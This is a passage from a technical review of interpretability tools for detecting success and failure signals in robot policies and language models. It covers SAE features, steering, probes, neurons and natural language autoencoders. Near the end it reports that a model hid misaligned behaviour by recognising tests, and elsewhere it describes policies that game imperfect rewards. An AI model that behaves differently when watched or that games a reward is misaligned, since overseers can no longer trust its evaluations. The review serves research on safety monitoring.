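| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, OpenVLA's failed attempts run until time is up, so the length of an attempt alone could distinguish successes from failures almost perfectly. For LingBot-VLA, the researchers removed this cue by scoring only the opening frames, and the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.72. Scoring only those frames isn't a fair test of the pot task, because 58 of its 91 failures happened later, after the robot had grasped the pot. In all 24 failures on the bell task, the robot stopped short of the bell, so the AUROC of 0.72 there is more informative.

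The detector does more than track how long an attempt has lasted. On OpenVLA and π0.5 in simulation, its median alarm came 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, while a rule triggered when an attempt had outlasted 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps. But the detector still mostly detects failures already in progress. In the best OpenVLA version, only 7% to 21% of alarms came before the failure began.

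The confidence intervals for the real-robot scores in the table include chance level. An operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little failing behavior to detect, and each task had only eight successful attempts.

### What carries over to an unseen task?

For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues kept one of the ten tasks in each LIBERO collection out of all training. Many of the names given to features were still accurate on the held-out task. This result challenges earlier work, which by their account classed fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features as general. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier dictionary averaging all the tokens in a frame, while theirs reads each token separately. If they are right, the averaging used by Rogers and colleagues may also have obscured features that several tasks share.

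Steering also worked on the unseen task. For 12 of 14 movements, clamping one feature to 1.5 times its maximum raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or random directions in the same way raised it by no more than 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the features generalise across tasks and affect behaviour, but they represent movements rather than success or failure.

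The failure detector has no comparable result for the unseen task alone, because its scores combine that task with new starting positions for familiar tasks. If the unseen task contributed all 20 of its starting positions, it supplied 20 of the 92 held-out attempts, so the combined scores could be high even if the detector did poorly on it. A separate AUROC for the unseen task would show how well the detector works on it.

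A named feature can also have the opposite effect from the one its name suggests. In π0.5, clamping a feature that reliably accompanied movement in one direction reduced the arm's movement that way from 36% of steps to 6%. All nine features the researchers checked pointed against the direction that would increase the named movement, and so did four supervised probes. A failure feature could behave the same way, so high activation before failures wouldn't show that turning it down helps.

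The 5% minimum is another reason to treat the explanations with caution. A feature labeled "gripper near bowl" can keep that label while missing 95% of the moments when the gripper is near the bowl, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy misjudged the distance. A language model that wrote diagnoses from the record named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record was right in 16.

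### Turning off features while the robot acts

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features tied to events such as grasping and releasing. They found key moments in the arm's path without using the sparse autoencoder, by choosing the fewest points that could reproduce the path when joined by straight lines. They grouped similar moments within each task by image, arm position, gripper state and time. Then they ranked features by how sharply their activation rose, fell or spiked within five steps of these moments.

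To test the top features, they ablated them one at a time throughout each rollout, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged:

| Part of the policy | Success without edits | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

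The action expert is the part of π0.5 that turns the backbone's representation into movements. Removing almost any highly ranked feature there stopped the robot from working, so the result is weak evidence about events in particular. In OpenVLA, the event features mattered more than features that were simply very active.

These features are shared across tasks. Jin and colleagues used events from one task to choose features in OpenVLA. Ablating them lowered the success rate by 17.8 percentage points on that task and 17.3 on a different one. A milder edit to π0.5's action expert lowered it by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. But removing a feature can cause failure even if the feature doesn't represent success or failure. Nearly every task requires the robot to reach, grasp and release, so ablating any feature involved in those movements would give this pattern.

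In a separate test that controlled for the size of the edit, the researchers reduced one event feature to 60% of its activation and compared this with equally large changes along other directions. For π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, 79.5% with a principal component (a direction of large variance) and 89.0% with a random direction. The SAE feature therefore lowered success only slightly more than the principal component, which comes from a much simpler method. In OpenVLA, none of the equally large changes had a clear effect, so its 19-point drop under full ablation has no size-matched control.

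Jin and colleagues also predicted outcomes from OpenVLA's activations but, unlike Rogers and colleagues, included the task as a baseline. The scores below are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on successes and on failures), so chance is 0.5.

| LIBERO collection | SAE features | Raw activations | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.794 | 0.976 | 0.550 |
| Object | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.636 |
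| Goal | 0.837 | 0.896 | 0.627 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.791 | 0.893 | 0.538 |

The features clearly contain more than the identity of the task. However, the predictor used averages over whole rollouts, which include the final phase and any time the robot spent stuck. The result therefore shows that a failed rollout can be recognised afterwards, which is much easier than predicting the failure in advance. The test rollouts also came from the same tasks as the training rollouts, so there is no evidence of transfer to new tasks.

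The gap between SAE features and raw activations suggests the SAE loses relevant information. When the researchers replaced OpenVLA's layer-31 activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. At layer 16 it fell to zero, although the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variance.

### Choosing actions by their feature score

If some features accompany success, a robot might do better by choosing actions that activate them. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, tested this on Octo-Base, a robot policy that generates short sequences of actions by diffusion. A small pilot had found SAE features associated with success. The experiment used a reward built from such features to choose among candidate action sequences, without further training.

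The selected sequences had much higher feature rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often:

| Way of choosing actions | Successes on four seeds |
|---|---|
| The native policy | 4 |
| The experiment's own sampler, without the reward | 3 |
| Highest SAE reward | 1 |
| Random candidate | 1 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 |

A feature that predicts success across rollouts can still be useless for choosing between two actions. The features in this study also reflected the task and its phase. Candidate actions at any given moment share the same task and starting phase, so the part of the reward that reflects these cannot help choose between them, and the rest may have little to do with progress.

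Suppose the policy draws eight candidates whose reward and progress follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Picking the candidate with the highest reward raises reward by 1.42 standard deviations on average, but progress by only 1.42ρ. If ρ is 0.05, progress rises by 0.07 standard deviations, so the robot's behaviour hardly improves. It could even get worse if the highest rewards go to unusual movements that take the robot into unfamiliar states.

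Four seeds are too few to tell which of these happened. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 40% to 100% for the native policy and 1% to 81% for the SAE reward. Even if using the reward doubled the true success rate from 25% under random selection to 50%, four attempts would produce at most one success 31% of the time. The comparison with the native policy is also hard to interpret because picking a random candidate did just as badly as using the SAE reward, so something about the selection procedure may have caused the failures, whatever the reward. The experiment does show that one can raise the feature reward without getting reliable success.

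In a larger experiment with a different kind of reward, *CriticHack* (2026) found a related problem, that optimising an imperfect reward can improve success at a task while making a particular mistake more common. Researchers trained robot policies to open a drawer, with rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores behaviour from images. Success rose in all five training runs, but so did the rate of failures involving the wrong object. In five other runs that rewarded actual task completion, success rose at least as much and the rate of those failures didn't change.

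There is little evidence that SAE rewards help. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a post on LessWrong, reports that a small language model trained with an SAE reward answered 76 of 100 mathematics questions correctly, compared with 74 for training on correct answers alone. Each method was run only once.

### Does steering towards success help?

Success features can be used indirectly, through a reward for choosing actions. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead pushed a policy's activations towards those seen in successful rollouts. They used SAE steering as one of the baselines for their method.

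They trained a separate SAE for each task, usually on about 15 rollouts. They kept features that fired on at least 0.5% of samples and whose average activation differed by at least a factor of two between successes and failures. The steering direction was

v = Σₖ (μₖ⁺ − μₖ⁻) dₖ

where μₖ⁺ and μₖ⁻ are feature k's average activations in successful and failed rollouts, and dₖ is its decoder direction. They scaled v to length 1 and added a multiple of it while the robot acted. A second baseline used the difference between the raw average activations. COAST itself rescales many directions at once, keeping those that are prominent in successes but not in failures.

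| Policy and benchmark | SAE direction | Raw difference | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | +17 | +4 | +33 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | +15 | +10 | +23 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | +8 | +10 | +25 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | +8 | 0 | +11 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | +9 | +2 | +15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | +10 | +3 | +16 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | +10 | +4 | +13 |

These are percentage-point changes in the average success rate with the version of COAST that applies the same edit throughout. The SAE direction raised the success rate in all seven settings, by 11 points on average. But Miao and colleagues tried four steering strengths on each task and reported the best result, using the same episodes to choose the strength and to evaluate it. For a task with a 43% success rate and 30 episodes per strength, the best of four independent results would be about 9 points too high even if steering had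 no effect.

That probably overstates the bias, since results at different strengths aren't fully independent. The raw difference was also tested at four strengths and scored at its best one, yet it gained only 5 points on average, so the SAE directions probably do help somewhat. Testing a random direction tuned the same way would give a better estimate of how much.

It is less clear whether these directions represent success. A failed rollout may spend most of its time stuck before the grasp, while a successful one spends more time carrying and placing the object. The difference between their average activations would then partly reflect the later phases of the task. Steering a stuck robot toward those phases could help even if the model doesn't represent success. For some tasks, the policy had also succeeded only two or three times, so the direction may reflect details of those few rollouts.

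Because each SAE direction belongs to one task, this part of the study can't reveal a success signal shared across tasks. Miao and colleagues tested transfer only with COAST, by fitting it on one task and applying it to another. They report that this often worked, and worked better when the two tasks' failure activations overlapped more (r = 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa). Overlap between success activations made no clear difference. These results would be consistent with robots' failures being more alike across tasks than their successes.

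The transfer results have problems. The paper lists only the two best source tasks for each target, which favours lucky results. Some of the reported gains are also impossible given the published baselines, such as a gain of 67 percentage points on a task that already succeeded 80% of the time. The abstract describes failures as similar across tasks and successes as task-specific, but the analysis describes the reverse, with success activations clustering uniformly across tasks and failure activations spreading into task-specific regions.

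A cleaner experiment would train one SAE on several tasks, build a success direction by comparing rollouts of the same task at the same phase, and apply it unchanged to a task left out of training. Feature 480 could also be tested on tasks without a moka pot. If it still rises whenever a robot gets stuck, it would at least be a general feature for stalling.

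## Are sparse dictionaries a good tool for finding general success and failure signals?

Researchers using a sparse dictionary can miss a general failure signal that the model has. The dictionary may split a broad concept into many narrow features, or a feature that looks broad may fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Both problems tend to get worse as the dictionary gets larger. The concept of "error" is especially vulnerable because it has so many subtypes.

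### One error feature or many?

A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet split into eleven in the largest. This feature splitting could happen to errors too. A small dictionary might have one feature that fires on all coding errors, while a larger one has separate features for type errors, null pointers and so on, but no feature for coding errors in general.

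In feature absorption, the general feature survives but goes silent wherever a more specific feature takes over. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "math" feature that doesn't fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead. In the invented coding example, these features would fire:

| Error in the text | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary, splitting | Larger dictionary, absorption |
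|---|---|---|---|
| Type error | "Error" | "Type error" | "Type error" |
| Null pointer | "Error" | "Null pointer" | "Null pointer" |
| Some rare error | "Error" | None | "Error" |

Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents any error with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the error is a null pointer. Most errors then give the activation (1, 0), and null pointers give (1, 1). A dictionary without absorption would have one feature for each direction. It would reconstruct a null pointer using both features at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty would be 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 if λ is 0.1.

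A second dictionary keeps (1, 0) as its "error" feature but adds a separate feature for null pointers, with direction (0.71, 0.71). It rebuilds (1, 1) equally well using only the null-pointer feature at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 0.14. The "error" feature must now be inactive on null pointers. An encoder direction of (1, −1) does this because it gives 1 for other errors and 0 for null pointers. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, even though the first describes the model better.

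The model in this example does have a general error signal, because the first coordinate is 1 for every error. A probe that read this coordinate would detect them all. But in the second dictionary, the "error" feature has zero activation on every null pointer, so ablating it on those inputs would change nothing. A researcher who relied on this dictionary might wrongly conclude that the model handles null pointers without a general signal.

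Absorption can also mislead a search for the best feature. In a test set where 40% of the errors are type errors, 25% are null pointer errors and 35% are of other kinds, the general feature in the last column of the table catches only that last 35%. The type-error feature catches 40%, so it looks like the better error detector.

These problems would matter less if models had canonical units, a single list of basic features that any good dictionary would recover. Splitting is evidence against this, since the list changes with the dictionary's size. The list can also change when size and data stay the same. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite work by Paulo and Belrose whose title reports that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

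If one dictionary lacks a general failure feature, that is weak evidence that the model has no general failure signal. Finding such a feature is stronger evidence that the signal exists, but the model itself may not treat those failures as one kind of thing. Searching dictionaries of several sizes and ablating related features together would help with both problems.

### How often do clear features have gaps?

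Tian and colleagues measured feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those known to activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short snippets that activate the feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. GPT-4.1-mini never saw a label for the feature, so an inaccurate label couldn't lower the score.

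Researchers tested a dictionary of about 1 million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by checking whether features fired on new snippets written to resemble their real examples. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new snippets, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. People who checked a sample of the snippets that failed to activate a feature rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples, so the low scores weren't mainly due to badly written snippets. Across seven types of sparse autoencoder (SAE), average sensitivity, the share of new snippets that activate a feature, fell as dictionaries grew.

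These figures may be too optimistic for failure features. The researchers excluded features that fired too rarely or that often stopped firing when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. These two filters removed 79% of the sampled features. A feature for "this attempt is going badly" might need hundreds of tokens of context, in which case the second filter would have removed it.

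The method also can't reliably detect absorption. If the "error" feature doesn't activate on null pointer errors, its 15 examples won't include any, the new snippets probably won't either, and the feature could get a perfect score. Finding that gap requires an independent collection of known errors, sorted by kind.

### Do detectors made from features transfer better?

In theory, a detector that uses a few meaningful features should carry over to new tasks better than one that can use every accidental cue in the raw activations. If this were true, dictionaries would be well suited to finding general failure signals.

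Google DeepMind's interpretability team also predicted that probes on sparse features would generalise better to data unlike their training data, but found that this was mostly false (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team also had poor results using SAEs for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

Absorption may be part of the reason. A probe that relies on a few features can miss cases where those features fail to fire, and these misses could matter much more on a new task than on the training tasks. A probe on the raw activations doesn't have this problem, although it can pick up other accidental cues.

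The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now believes it made significant tactical mistakes. It measured progress mainly by how accurately a dictionary could reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, but found it hard to say what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant for any use of the dictionary. The team learned far more from what it calls proxy tasks, concrete tests chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. For a failure feature, a suitable proxy task would be to predict which of two attempts at the same unseen task will fail.

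Other comparisons with probes are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues as part of recent work questioning the quality of SAEs relative to supervised methods. In the GPT-2 audit, a probe on raw activations predicted failure about as well as one on dictionary features, and for OpenVLA the raw activations did better. But in the vulnerability detectors in *SAGE*, an SAE trained without labels beat a linear probe by a wide margin. The GPT-2, OpenVLA and *SAGE* comparisons did not test transfer to a new kind of task, where the DeepMind result is most relevant.

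### Can anyone tell which dictionary is better?

Splitting and absorption depend on how a dictionary is trained, so better training might reduce them. Researchers need reliable measures of dictionary quality to tell whether it has. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and advises against using two of them.

The first, targeted probe perturbation, starts with probes for several related classes, such as different professions. It ablates the features that most affect one probe, then checks whether that probe's performance drops more than that of the others. The second, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It ablates the features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much the bias falls.

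When Chanin ablated the top 500 features, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Targeted probe perturbation was also very noisy. With the top 50 features ablated, the standard deviation across five runs on the same dictionary was 23% of the mean. In a synthetic test, where the true features are known, better dictionaries scored lower on spurious correlation removal when many features were ablated.

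These two measures test almost the same thing as a good ablation test of a failure feature, which checks whether removing the feature damages one thing more than related things. The audit therefore makes a high score on these measures a poor reason to trust a dictionary for that test, though it doesn't invalidate a careful experiment on a single feature.

The most reliable measure is the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on a few dictionary features, using 113 datasets. On one of Google's public dictionaries, average accuracy was 76.3% with the single best feature and 80.0% with five. Repeated runs varied by about 0.2%, so the gain is real. It suggests that one feature often doesn't capture everything the dictionary contains about a concept.

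Even SAEBench could barely distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and 4 of those 7 measure only reconstruction. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. SAEBench therefore probably couldn't show whether a new type of SAE was better at finding general features.

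### Finding signals that nobody thought to label

The main advantage of a dictionary is that it can be trained without labels. A probe for failure can find only what its labels describe, and those labels usually record whether an attempt failed, not why. An agent might have separate internal signals for a broken tool, for repeating the same steps and for a misunderstood request. A probe trained on outcomes would blend these signals into one direction, whereas a dictionary might separate them. Splitting would then be useful because it would show which kinds of failure the model distinguishes.

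Named features can also help researchers spot a bad detector, as in the GPT-2 audit. A probe with the same accuracy would have given them fewer clues, because its weights are spread over hundreds of activations with no obvious meaning. Nanda and colleagues likewise still consider SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things.

Dictionary features may also be better for steering than critics had thought. The criticism came mainly from the steering benchmark AxBench, on which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor feature labels were partly to blame. Instead of labels written by a language model, they used the topic tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags of the posts on which the features fired, kept the best matches, and steered the model with each of those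 features.

AxBench rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The total score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. With the new labels, SAE steering on several of the sites came close to the published score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting the model to mention the topic still worked better.

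The features mostly had the effects their tags implied, even when Jørgensen and Hansen chose them only by what activated them. This is compatible with the finding by Arad and colleagues that few features both respond to a concept and promote it, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 features.

That selection also makes the result less informative about failure features. The method finds features that have a good label, but someone looking for a failure feature starts with the label and has to use whichever feature in the dictionary fits it best. The tags were simple topics such as baseball, and prompting also improved with them, so some of the gain probably came from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one setting for all of them.

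Their matching score is useful in its own right, because it removes the effect of the base rate from F1. Let R be a detector's recall, A the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, and π₀ a base rate that the researcher chooses. The calibrated F1 is

F1ᶜ = 2R / (1 + R + A(1 − π₀)/π₀)

With π₀ = 0.5, a detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on any dataset. Tahimic and Cheng's failure detector scores 0.665 and their success detector scores 0.678, so the large gap between the two detectors' ordinary F1 scores nearly disappears.

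### Probes and neurons

Linear probes are the obvious alternative when the kind of failure is already known. They take little compute and need no dictionary, and most of the evidence on failure prediction in reasoning models and agents comes from them. Their main weakness is that a high score may reflect only the difficulty of the task, as the two Django bugs show.

Researchers can also study the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its MLP blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so researchers can steer with that vector as they would with a dictionary feature. The usual objection to using neurons this way is superposition.

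Several groups now dispute this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and use them to trace how a model produces an output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on every forward pass, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

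That 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. It doesn't show that a description could distinguish a neuron that responds to the word "error" from one that responds to failing attempts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the main early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job, such as whether type errors and null pointers are one job or two.

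One clear advantage of neurons is that they belong to the model, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size or worry that a different random seed would give different features. Their granularity can still vary, though. Cammarata found that a small image model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars. A small language model might similarly have a general error neuron and a larger one only specific ones, but that difference would come from the models rather than the choice of dictionary size.

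Neurons seem to be useful but not outstanding detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Harmful text is something the model reads, so detecting it is closer to recognizing errors than to predicting failure.

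### Explanations in ordinary language

Dictionaries and neurons both limit a description to a fixed set of parts, while Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use free text. The introductory post, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that SAEs and similar tools have taught Anthropic a great deal, but that experts still have to interpret their output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first takes a single activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second attempts to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variance in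 the originals.

This reward does not depend on whether the text is true, and the explanations sometimes contain false details. For example, an explanation of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

One of their case studies suggests how to look for a failure signal. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The researchers searched the explanations for names of languages and found the name of the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it. A similar search could work with agents. One could search the explanations from many attempts at the same task for phrases such as "stuck" or "won't work", and check whether these appear earlier or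 more often in attempts that go on to fail. Free text could describe a failed proof and a failed booking in the same words, so this search wouldn't depend on a dictionary having one feature for both. But the explanations might just repeat what the agent had written, so the search would still need the usual controls for wording.

Natural language autoencoders also allow a causal test. Researchers edit an explanation, rebuild one activation from the original and another from the edited version, and steer with the difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to describe a mouse. With strong enough steering, this redirected the rhyme about half the time. In another simplified experiment, the same procedure changed which responses the model expected to be rewarded. Expected reward is related to a success signal, although a response can earn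 a reward without completing the task. To test for a failure signal, researchers could change "this approach is failing" to "this approach is working" and see whether the agent stops rechecking its work.

The Jacobian lens, a related Anthropic tool, reads out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers as a list of tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describe a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens could show whether words like "wrong" appear at these layers before the model writes them, but it would probably miss a failure signal that has no matching word.

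### Why laboratories are moving away from full decomposition

The DeepMind post reported disappointing results and announced a change of strategy. Nanda and colleagues had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks in favour of solving specific safety problems with whatever method works. Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's standard tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They needed only one direction that affected the behaviour, not a full list of the model's features.

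Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's earlier main aim as understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Its stated priorities include monitoring for misalignment that isn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

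Lindsey's first reasons concern the needs of safety work rather than any failure of dictionaries, so the announcement is weaker evidence against SAEs than DeepMind's results are. Anthropic continued to publish work on features during 2026. The May *Circuits Updates* include a note on using features' downstream connections to predict which ones will steer a model, and the June issue introduces turn-averaged SAEs.

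One of Lindsey's reasons, that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, applies directly to failure signals. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. When an agent writes "I'm stuck", a monitor can read it, and a researcher can't easily tell whether an internal signal reflects the failure or just the words. If agents stop writing such things, internal signals will be more valuable to monitors. The signals will also be easier to interpret, because one that rises when an agent fails without saying so can't just reflect the agent's words.
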